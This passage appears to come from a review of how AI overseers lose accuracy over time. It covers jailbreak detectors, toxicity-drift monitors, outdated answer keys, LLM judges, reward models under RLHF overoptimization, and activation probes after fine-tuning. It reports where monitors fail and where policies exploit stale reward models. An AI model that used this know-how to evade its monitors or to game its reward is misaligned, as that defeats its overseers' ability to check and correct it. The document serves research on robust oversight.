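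| Period | False-positive rate | Fixed detector misses | Weekly retraining on own labels misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test period | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Whole test period | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Last month only | 1% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Last month only | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

Retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better over the whole period. The method worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so last week's detector could still label nearly all of this week's prompts correctly.

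These rates are based on few cases. One in a thousand of the harmless requests is about 20 requests, and a 5.5% miss rate in the last month is also about 20 missed jailbreaks. When the researchers repeated the main experiment ten times, the fixed detector's average result was uncertain by two percentage points either way.

Self-labelling also worked poorly when the detector started with too few human labels. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 3.7% with retraining every two months, more than the 2.0% missed by a detector that was never retrained. Self-labelling also raised misses, from 3.6% to 4.4%, when the researchers retrained only the last layer of the model to save computing power. Human labels gave good results in both cases,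 which suggests that the cause was errors in the detector's own labels, a general risk of self-labelling.

A sudden change would be harder to keep up with, so Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, which examines what a prompt does rather than how it looks. If a model's answer seems harmful, the system separates the suspicious wording from the request and checks whether that wording also gets a model to answer other harmful requests. It needs no labelled jailbreaks. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, but only 81.5% of all attempts, since it isn't meant to catch the ones that fail.

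Active monitoring does worse than the self-trained detector on familiar jailbreaks but much better on unfamiliar ones. The researchers tested both on two kinds of computer-generated attack that did not appear in the data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. The low miss rates in the table therefore apply to gradual change and are little guide to how well the detector would catch a new technique.

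Piet and colleagues found that active monitoring did not lose accuracy over the ten months. It could still go stale, because it depends on a separate moderation classifier to recognise harmful answers, and that classifier can become outdated.

Piet and colleagues assume in their benchmark that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it, which removes one of the main reasons to expect a real safety classifier to decay. They also assume that the right label for a prompt never changes, so the results don't cover cases where a company rewrites its policy. The benchmark includes only jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, that work in a single message and that can be reused for many purposes.

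The researchers reconstructed the timing of most attacks. About 3,000 of the 3,900 attacks come from 76 distinct jailbreaks on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers used archived vote counts to guess which jailbreaks people would have tried each day, assuming that half the users picked those with the most votes and half picked those gaining votes fastest. Because votes accumulate, a popular jailbreak could stay in the sample long after real attackers had moved on. This may have made the drift look slower than it was, and self-labelling depends on slow drift.

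All the data are from 2023, and models and attacks have changed a great deal since. The study is good evidence that a fixed jailbreak detector loses accuracy within months, but its figure of about five points in nine months is too dated to base an update schedule on today.

### When overall statistics look stable

Operators can't measure misses directly without labels, so they often watch for changes in the incoming text. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail in toxicity moderation. They trained a classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and applied it to 6,500 comments from 2017. They measured overall change by comparing how often short character sequences appeared in the two sets, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.0775, far below their alarm level of 0.30.

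Meanwhile, the share of comments attacking people for their identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier had risen by 1.23 points. Both increases exceeded the half-point alarm level that Xin and colleagues had set.

If 3% of comments are of a new kind and the other 97% stay the same, overall character frequencies can hardly change, even if the classifier gets every comment of the new kind wrong. Ordinary changes in topic can easily shift those frequencies more.

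Part of the contrast comes from the choice of alarm levels. Xin and colleagues also trained a classifier on one dataset (Jigsaw) and tested it on another (DynaHate), which people had written specifically to fool hate-speech classifiers. The distance was 0.2796, so even switching datasets did not set off the overall alarm. A lower alarm level might have caught the change in 2017 too, though perhaps with many false alarms.

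More worryingly, every monitor that fired on the 2017 comments needed human labels. Those that used only the classifier's own output did not fire. The classifier's average uncertainty barely rose, and its average toxicity score and the share of comments it flagged fell very slightly. On DynaHate, these measures rose sharply. An operator without labels would therefore have noticed the switch to another dataset but not the gradual change within one.

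After an alarm, Xin and colleagues updated the classifier on 800 recent comments, favouring toxic comments it was likely to miss, harmless ones it was likely to flag, and borderline cases. The share of toxic comments it caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Updating on 800 random comments, half of them toxic, raised the share to 85.0% on Civil Comments and 81.7% on DynaHate.

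It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the training. The original classifier kept the threshold set for its old data, but each updated classifier got a new one, chosen on recent comments to catch 85% of the toxic ones. The 85.2% on DynaHate is almost exactly that target. Resetting the old classifier's threshold might have produced much of the improvement, but Xin and colleagues don't report that comparison. On DynaHate, the macro F1 score, which gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight, did not measurably change.

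The advantage over random selection is also uncertain. Judging by the published miss figures, about half the Civil Comments test set was toxic when the selective update was tested, but only a third when the random one was, so the two may not have been tested on the same data. Selective updating may save computing time, but it didn't save any labelling in this experiment, because choosing the 800 comments required labels for the whole pool of candidates.

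### Answer keys that are out of date

An answer key goes stale when the facts change and nobody edits it. Developers use keys to grade factual answers in evaluation and as a source of rewards in training, so a model graded with an outdated key gets a lower score for being right. For example, the SelfAware benchmark, released in 2023, still gives China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

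Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular benchmarks in July 2025. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those whose correct answer can change, and searched the web for the current answers. For each of the $n$ time-sensitive questions, let $y_i$ be the answer in the key, $y_i^*$ the current answer and $\hat y_i$ the answer from the model under test. Their three measures are

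$$\mathrm{DDS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i\neq y_i^*],$$

$$\mathrm{EMR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y_i^*\ \text{and}\ \hat y_i\neq y_i],$$

$$\mathrm{TAG}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y_i^*]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]\big).$$

The dataset drift score (DDS) is the share of these questions whose answer key is outdated. The evaluation misleading rate (EMR) is the share on which the model gives the current answer but is marked wrong under the key. The temporal alignment gap (TAG) is the model's accuracy against current facts minus its accuracy against the key. The TAG can be near zero even when the key is outdated, because wrongly rejected new answers can cancel out wrongly accepted old ones.

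A reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper calculated the fourth column below by multiplying the share of questions that are time-sensitive by the share of those with outdated answers. The last column gives the range across the eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested.

| Benchmark (release year) | Time-sensitive share | Outdated, of time-sensitive questions | Outdated, of all questions | Correct new answers marked wrong, of time-sensitive questions |
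|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% | 11–22% |

The figure of 64% outdated answers for BoolQ can't be right if the paper's other figures are. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% where the answer key marked that answer wrong. The current answer matched the key on the other 60.7%, so at most 39.3% of the key's answers to these questions can be outdated. The published scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions (63.78% and 24.19%) are also identical to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the same questions, which may be a copying error.

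The scores for the other three benchmarks, between 28% and 37%, don't have this problem but may still be somewhat too high. In a sample of 105 questions, the web search found the right answer about 90% of the time. When it found a wrong answer, a correct answer key would usually have counted as outdated.

Jiang and colleagues' reviewer questioned how much this matters, since in three of the five benchmarks it affects at most about 3% of questions. Jiang and colleagues replied that the bias arises only on time-sensitive questions, so averaging it over the whole benchmark understates it. They added that some questions come with an outdated passage. When one model was given BoolQ's passages, its TAG fell from 2.7% to −12.2% because it answered from the old text.

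How much outdated answers matter depends on what the key is used for. GPT-4o-mini would lose between 0.4% and 4.5% of its total score to them, which matters only when it is compared with models of similar quality. It was among the models that lost most, because it knew more of the new answers. Outdated answers matter more to someone using the same key to check whether a model is up to date, because that check depends on the questions where the key is least reliable.

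### Judges whose knowledge ends too early

A language model judge can replace a fixed answer key, but it also goes out of date, because its training data ends at a knowledge cutoff. *RealFactBench* (2025) tested models as fact-checkers and found that GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.07% on claims from before 2024 and 48.74% on claims from 2025. The later claims may also have been harder, but a 21-point drop is difficult to explain by that alone.

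Giving a grading model the correct answer may not prevent outdated grades, because the model may not use that answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates when a model's knowledge ends, gives an example. The boxer George Foreman died in March 2025. If asked for the date of his death, a model with older knowledge might reply that he is alive, and the grading model could find this reasonable and give it a high score. Some answers about events after a model's cutoff got full marks, which *LLMLagBench* treats as a sign of such grading errors.

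Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave thirteen judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked only whether the candidate matched the reference. Then they replaced the reference with a false one. A judge that followed its instructions would accept a candidate that matched the false reference, but many judges rejected such candidates.

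The table shows their results on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change at different speeds. The researchers replaced the answer with either a random one of the same type (such as any person's name) or a plausible alternative.

| Judge | Accuracy before a random swap | After it | Accuracy before a plausible swap | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 64.3% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
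| Qwen-3-30B | 98.1% | 69.7% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 97.7% | 93.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.1% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

Real changes are more like the plausible swaps, since a new prime minister is usually a known politician, not a random name. Judges were also more willing to accept a false reference when the question was about a fast-changing fact, probably because they held no firm belief about it. Both points suggest the large drops after random swaps overstate the problem for real changes. The greater risk seems to be a fact that changes after staying the same for decades.

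Explicit instructions helped GPT-4o only partly, reducing its loss on FreshQA after random swaps from 32.8 points to 21.5. Asking the model to reason step by step almost removed the loss after plausible swaps but slightly increased the loss after random ones.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem. That holds within the older model families they tested, but GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset. *Task Matters* (2025) also found, in a small check of 50 examples, that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when grading, and it suggests that stronger models may be worse. It bases that suggestion on GPT-5.2's performance on a different task, in which the model had to answer from memory despite contradictory text. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge, so their result is better evidence about grading.

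A strong judge with clear criteria can apparently grade recent events well. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests whether AI agents notice that someone has died or left a post, using events after every agent's cutoff. One author labelled 800 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and disagreed with the judge on only six. But the judge's cutoff may have been later than some of these events, so this doesn't show that it would do as well on news it had never seen.

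A published cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model will treat as true. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four small open-weight models on facts that had changed. Even in cases where a model could give the newer fact if the question mentioned the date, it preferred the older one 4% to 10% of the time. A judge can therefore be out of date about facts that were in its training data.

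In training, an outdated judge may do more harm than an outdated key. Yue and Vance found that when a judge wrongly accepted individual answers, the model it trained memorised them, but this had almost no effect on its answers to new questions. By contrast, the model that learned to refuse questions about the capitals of former states also withheld most of the answers its judge would have accepted. By analogy, a key with a few outdated entries might teach a model only those errors, while a judge that rejects most answers about recent events could teach it to avoid recent events altogether.

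## Can a judge trained on older outputs score newer models?

A judge trained on older outputs can usually score newer models, but less accurately. In the most direct test so far, judges trained on weaker models' answers were one to six percentage points less accurate on stronger models' answers. Retraining them on the stronger models' answers raised their accuracy by about four points on average.

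An overseer can meet unfamiliar outputs in two ways. Within one training run, the supervised model changes step by step as it learns to raise the overseer's score. Between generations, a developer replaces the model with a successor, which may never have trained against that overseer. Exploitation is mainly a risk within a training run, so findings from one setting may not hold in the other. (A rented judge can also change without notice, but in these experiments only the researchers change it.)

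### How a reward model learns from comparisons

To turn people's comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer $a$ to a request $s$ a score $R(s,a)$ and makes the chance that a person prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s)=\sigma\big(R(s,a_1)-R(s,a_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

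A lead of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to maximize the probability of the choices people made, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(R(s,a_w)-R(s,a_l))$, where $a_w$ is the preferred answer and $a_l$ is the rejected one.

The comparisons determine scores only for answers like the ones compared. Suppose the training answers are all between 50 and 150 words long, and people prefer the longer ones because they contain more detail. A reward model that has learned to count words fits these data as well as one that has learned to recognize detail. The two would give different scores to 600 words of padding, and nothing in the training data shows which score is right. The reward model still scores the padding, and that score looks no different from its other scores.

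Researchers at Scale AI tested this crudely in 2023 with the random-word experiment described earlier. Newer studies use answers from models that have actually changed.

### Overoptimization as distribution shift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the whole process, from comparing answers to training on the reward. The reward model learns only from answers that the starting model gave before training on the reward began. As that training goes on, the model being trained gives answers that are less like those.

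*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual outcome, which researchers call overoptimization. The reward keeps rising, but quality as people would judge it rises only for a while and then often falls. This is how the exploitation described in the first section develops over a training run.

To see when quality starts to fall, researchers would need human ratings throughout the run, which are expensive. Most therefore use a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labels the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, and researchers can check the smaller model against it at any time. The gold model's preferences never change, so these experiments don't account for changes in human standards.

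Developers commonly limit overoptimization by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. This keeps the model's outputs within the range that the reward model scores fairly accurately, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that collecting more comparisons from the starting model, even an unlimited number, would not solve the problem. A reward model is simpler than the preferences it imitates, so it can only approximate them, and the best approximation depends on which answers matter most. Similarly, a straight line fitted to the left half of a curve has the wrong slope for the right half, no matter how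 many points it is fitted to.

Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it doesn't approach the right value as the amount of data grows. Here, the reward model's parameters approach the best ones for the starting model's answers, but training requires the best ones for the current model's answers. If the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly, the same parameters would be best for both.

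### Reweighting old comparisons

A developer can correct for this without new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current model's output. If $\pi_1$ is the starting model and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight of a comparison is

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(a_w\mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w\mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l\mid s)}.$$

A pair of answers that the current model is three times as likely to write as the old model was counts three times as much. With these importance weights, the average loss on the old comparisons equals, in expectation, the loss on comparisons from the current model. The method assumes that people would still choose the same answer from any given pair, so it corrects only for covariate shift.

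Importance weights quickly become extreme. If each of the 50 words in an answer becomes twice as likely, the whole answer becomes about $10^{15}$ times as likely, and a few comparisons would outweigh all the rest. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. In their language-model experiments, they therefore capped the ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. After that, no comparison could gain even 1% in weight, and one that had become a million times less likely kept almost 99% of its weight.

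The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 answers that the supervised model generated. The gold model then compared the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. With standard training, the trained model's summaries won 62.9% of the time, averaged over three runs. The new method raised this to 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two, and increased computing time by about a fifth. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at two to four points.

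The importance weights may have contributed little to this. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty at each retraining, so that it measured distance from the latest model instead of the original one. In a separate single run, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing the penalty alone raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The remaining gain of one to four points is about as large as the variation between runs. Ackermann and colleagues don't report results for retraining the reward model without the weights, so even this gain may come from the retraining rather than the weights.

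The argument that a fixed reward model goes wrong is much stronger than the evidence that this repair works. The clearest support for full-strength weights comes from a toy problem in which each "answer" is a point on a plane. There, the reward model became less accurate as the supervised model moved, weighted retraining restored its accuracy, and three rounds came close to the best possible result.

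### Collecting new comparisons

The more expensive solution is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect comparisons of the latest model's answers, refit the reward model and train again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of this, again with a gold model in place of people. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

In the first round, quality collapsed and the gold score became negative once the model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the models could move just as far and keep a positive score. This held even when Wolf and colleagues fitted each reward model only to the newest comparisons. Those reward models had no more data than the first, so the benefit must have come from which answers they were trained on.

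Old comparisons were still useful, however. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, clearly better than using only the newest comparisons or a fixed-size sample from every round. Part of that advantage came from having more data, since the pooled set was four times as large by the fourth round. Someone refreshing a reward model has good reason to add new comparisons to the old ones instead of replacing them.

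The gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four with every method. Restarting the supervised model from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. Models that continued from the previous round's result often failed to recover once they had overoptimized, even with a better reward model. So updating the overseer doesn't necessarily undo what a model has learned from a stale one.

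The models were very small (410 million parameters for the supervised model and 70 or 160 million for the reward models), so the pattern is more informative than the number of rounds.

### Updating the overseer during training

Several groups now continually update the overseer while the model it oversees trains. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls this "evaluator–policy co-evolution" ("policy" is the usual term for the model in training). The main difficulty is getting new labels, since people can't compare answers at every training step.

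*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that keeps training without new labels. At each step, it scores a group of answers to the same request, then trains on the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. It also reads the internal activations of the model it supervises, which change as that model learns.

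When Huang and colleagues updated the reward model using the activations, the share of summaries that beat the reference rose to 81.6%, from 75.3% with a frozen reward model, and the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on a standard test rose from 30.2% to 38.2%. When they left out the activations and updated only the reward model's final scoring layer on its own verdicts, the chatbot's win rate rose only to 31.8%, and the share of summaries that beat the reference fell to 66.9%. Piet and colleagues had a similar problem when they retrained only the last layer of their jailbreak detector on the detector's own labels.

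Huang and colleagues also found that the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. The gain is encouraging, but testing for staleness requires measuring accuracy on the answers the supervised model was writing by the end, which the fixed set doesn't do.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, reuse human-written critiques to keep training labels current. The model they supervise is a judge that learns to compare two answers and explain its choice in a written critique. For some pairs of answers, a person has already written a critique, and a language model can check any new critique against it. These checks supply fresh training labels, however much the judge's writing has changed. Wang and colleagues use these labels to keep updating a second reward model, which scores critiques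 of pairs that no person has reviewed. They report results comparable to having human critiques for every pair.

An update also has to use the newer model's outputs. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the evaluator writes scoring criteria for another model's answers. After that model had improved, training the evaluator on the model's new answers helped more than further training on its old ones, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. Further training on the old answers sometimes made the evaluator worse.

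*CoRe* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models that generate video. The gap between a fixed reward model's average scores for generated and real videos kept growing during training, while the gap for a continually updated reward model stayed near zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training method itself seems to keep the gap small.

Developers also have to choose when to update. Ackermann and colleagues got better results from retraining after every 100,000 answers than after every 50,000 or 25,000, probably because part of their training algorithm had to restart each time. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) instead updates the evaluator when rewards stay saturated, meaning that they no longer separate better answers from worse ones.

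### Change between model generations

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges trained on answers from one generation of models can score answers from the next. Each judge is given a question and two answers. The researchers treat the distribution of questions and the distribution of answers separately, so they can vary either the questions or the answering models while holding the other fixed.

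The researchers sorted nine open-weight models into two groups by how often each solved competition-style maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. Models in the weak group, which includes Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems per attempt. Those in the strong group, which includes Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%. The weak group represents current models, and the strong group represents future ones.

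For each question, Singh and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model and asked the judge to pick the correct one. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a verdict as right only if it chose correctly both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

They trained three models as judges, each in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learned to imitate correct verdicts, with explanations, written by GPT-4o. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned to favour a correct verdict over an incorrect one. The third recipe combined the two. If $J_{\text{weak}}$ is a judge trained on weak models' answers, $J_{\text{strong}}$ one trained on strong models' answers, and the subscript of Acc shows whose answers they judge, the two main measures are

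$$\mathrm{FutureProof}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}}),$$

$$\mathrm{RefreshAdvantage}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}).$$

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it scores newer models. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained by retraining the judge, and it estimates the recoverable part of the error defined in the first section. The table gives accuracy on questions the judges had not seen in training.

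| Judge | Training | Weak-trained judge, weak answers | Weak-trained judge, strong answers | Strong-trained judge, strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% | – |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% |
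| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% | – |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-24B | Both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

All nine trained judges did worse on the strong models' answers, by 3.6 points on average. The untrained models also did worse, by 3.5 points on average, although they had no judge training data to go stale. Strong models' wrong answers are probably more convincing, which makes them harder to judge. FutureProof therefore reflects both staleness and difficulty, and based on these figures, difficulty could account for most of the drop.

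RefreshAdvantage is better evidence of staleness because it compares two judges on the same answers. It was positive in all nine cases and averaged 4.1 points. The strong-trained judges did about one point worse on average than the weak-trained ones on weak models' answers, so they weren't simply better at everything. Because that gap is small, a developer can replace an old judge with a refreshed one and lose little when scoring older models.

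The largest gain from retraining was 7.6 points, for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe. The paper's text attributes this gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but the published scores show a gain of 4.4 points for that combination. Retraining with SFT alone gained 0.3 to 2.0 points, which could be chance, since each accuracy figure comes from 2,500 pairs and is uncertain by about two points either way.

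The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge. There, the old judges lost at most 1.8 points on strong models' answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points.

### Updating an old judge or training a new one

Training a new judge from scratch costs more than updating an old one, so Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, in which they trained the weak-trained DPO judges further on strong models' answers. They conclude that this almost removes the advantage of starting from scratch for the two Mistral judges, but their published scores don't support that conclusion.

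| DPO judge | Strong answers: old judge | Strong answers: updated | Strong answers: new from scratch | Weak answers: old judge | Weak answers: updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% | 39.4% | 40.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% | 68.6% | 66.8% |

The updated judges were still about four points behind the new ones on strong models' answers. For Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, the difference between the updated judges' accuracy on strong and weak models' answers nearly disappeared, but mainly because they got worse on the weak models' answers. Someone tracking only FutureProof would have seen this as an improvement.

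This comparison may understate the benefit of continual training. The updated judges made only one pass through the strong models' answers, while the new judges made three, so longer updating might have closed more of the gap.

### New questions can cost as much as new models

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of new questions. They compared each judge's accuracy on new answers to questions from its training set with its accuracy on answers to unseen questions, using answers from the same group of models in both cases. On the maths problems, unseen questions lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 4.9 points on average and by as much as 10.2.

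The two sets of questions were about equally hard for the untrained models, so the trained judges had probably memorised something about the questions they had seen. A judge tested on its training questions will therefore look better than it is, even if every answer in the test is new. A refresh should include recent questions as well as recent answers.

The shelf-life study uses weak and strong models to stand in for older and newer ones. The strong models are mostly newer, but some are also far larger, and a real successor may differ from its predecessor more in style or habits than in accuracy. All the models are well behind current ones.

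Each pair of answers in this test came from a single model, but developers often use a judge to compare a new model with an old one. If a stale judge is worse at recognising good answers from the new model, it could favour the old one, and the test wouldn't show it.

The questions all had answers that software could check. Developers mostly need judges for tasks without an answer key, such as giving advice, and it isn't known how much the results would differ on those tasks, or in which direction. The results also apply only to fine-tuned judges. A developer who uses a general model with written instructions has no training set to replace, and can rewrite the instructions or switch to a newer model.

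### A reward that stayed calibrated

The best evidence that a fixed overseer can stay accurate as a model changes comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026). Agnihotri and Kapoor used a 27-billion-parameter judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-1.7B, on maths problems. The judge read each solution and estimated the probability that the final answer was correct, without seeing the answer key. They adjusted the judge's probabilities once, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then froze it.

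Training lasted 100 steps of 256 answers each. Across all 25,600 answers, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points (the expected calibration error). This error did not grow during training, which matters more for staleness than its size. The average reward stayed four to six points below the model's true accuracy throughout. The model's score on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained on the answer key.

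This shows that a fixed reward can stay reliable as the supervised model changes. It also includes a small test across model families, since the four models that produced the labelled answers included Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini but no Qwen model.

Several conditions made the judge's task easier than in the studies where reward models failed. Whether a maths answer is correct doesn't depend on its style, and a judge 16 times as large as the supervised model may often be able to solve the problem itself, so it has less need to have seen similar answers before. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the reward models were smaller than the model they supervised and had to predict preferences.

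The run was also short, with about a quarter as many answers as the 100,000 that Ackermann and colleagues' supervised model generated before they first retrained its reward model. However, the maths solutions were much longer than that model's summaries. There was only one run for each reward, and the supervised model changed modestly, gaining less than five points on the test and writing solutions about a quarter longer.

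Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison suggests that these conditions mattered more than their method. They also trained with a judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model but scored in the usual way, from its next-word probabilities. Its calibration error was nearly twice as large, at 14.1 points, but its average reward also stayed a fairly steady 9 to 13 points below the truth. Neither judge got noticeably worse during the run.

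The calibration did fail when the problems changed. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the model only on the 1,758 problems that it mostly got wrong. The judge gave the answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.96 before. The calibration failure looks partly like label shift, because 36% of the answers used to adjust the judge were correct, about twice the share on the hard problems.

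Agnihotri and Kapoor propose readjusting the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but they haven't tried this yet. They did try the same approach on programming tasks, where the adjustment made for maths had left an error of 14.2 points. Readjusting on a hundred labelled programming answers reduced the error to 9.0 points.

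## Does a monitor of a model's internals survive a model update?

After a model update, a probe that reads the model's activations may still score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, yet flag 15 times as many harmless prompts as before. Compressing the model's weights barely affects a probe, but even a short round of extra training can make it much less reliable.

### What an update does to a probe

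Judges and safety classifiers read text, which has the same form whichever model wrote it. A probe reads numbers that depend on the model's weights. For a prompt $x$, let $z(x)$ be the activations at one layer of the model, usually a few thousand numbers. A linear probe computes the score

$$s(x)=w\cdot z(x)+b$$

and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold $T$. Developers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled prompts, then choose $T$, for example so that 1% of harmless prompts set off the alarm. Despite this simplicity, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

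When developers change the model's weights, the same prompt produces new activations $z'(x)$, and its score changes by $w\cdot(z'(x)-z(x))$. This is activation drift. Only movement along $w$ affects the score, however far the activations move at right angles to it. If every prompt's score changes by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but some harmless prompts may cross $T$. If the scores change by different amounts, the ranking can change too.

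### Compression and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in twelve ways without retraining the probes. Five updates were forms of quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. The other seven were fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Six of those used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. Duan trained three sets of these matrices (for general instructions, safety and privacy) and tested each set both separate from the weights and merged into them. The seventh, QLoRA, applied safety training to a model already quantized to 4 bits.

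Each combination of model, probe task, update, layer and random sample of training data counts as one cell. Duan tested 2,520 of them.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA as an add-on | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
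| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Developers design quantization to keep a model's outputs the same, and the activations apparently stay much the same too. Fine-tuning has no such constraint.

The number of cells overstates the amount of evidence. Each probe appears in five near-copies and at six layers, and the merged and unmerged add-ons gave almost identical results. The fine-tuning figures therefore come from about four training runs on each of two models. Those runs are enough to establish the very large contrast with quantization, but not to predict the loss for another model.

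The losses also varied with what the probe was looking for. The figures below cover all twelve updates.

| Probe task | AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in detection at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | −13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | −6.9 points |
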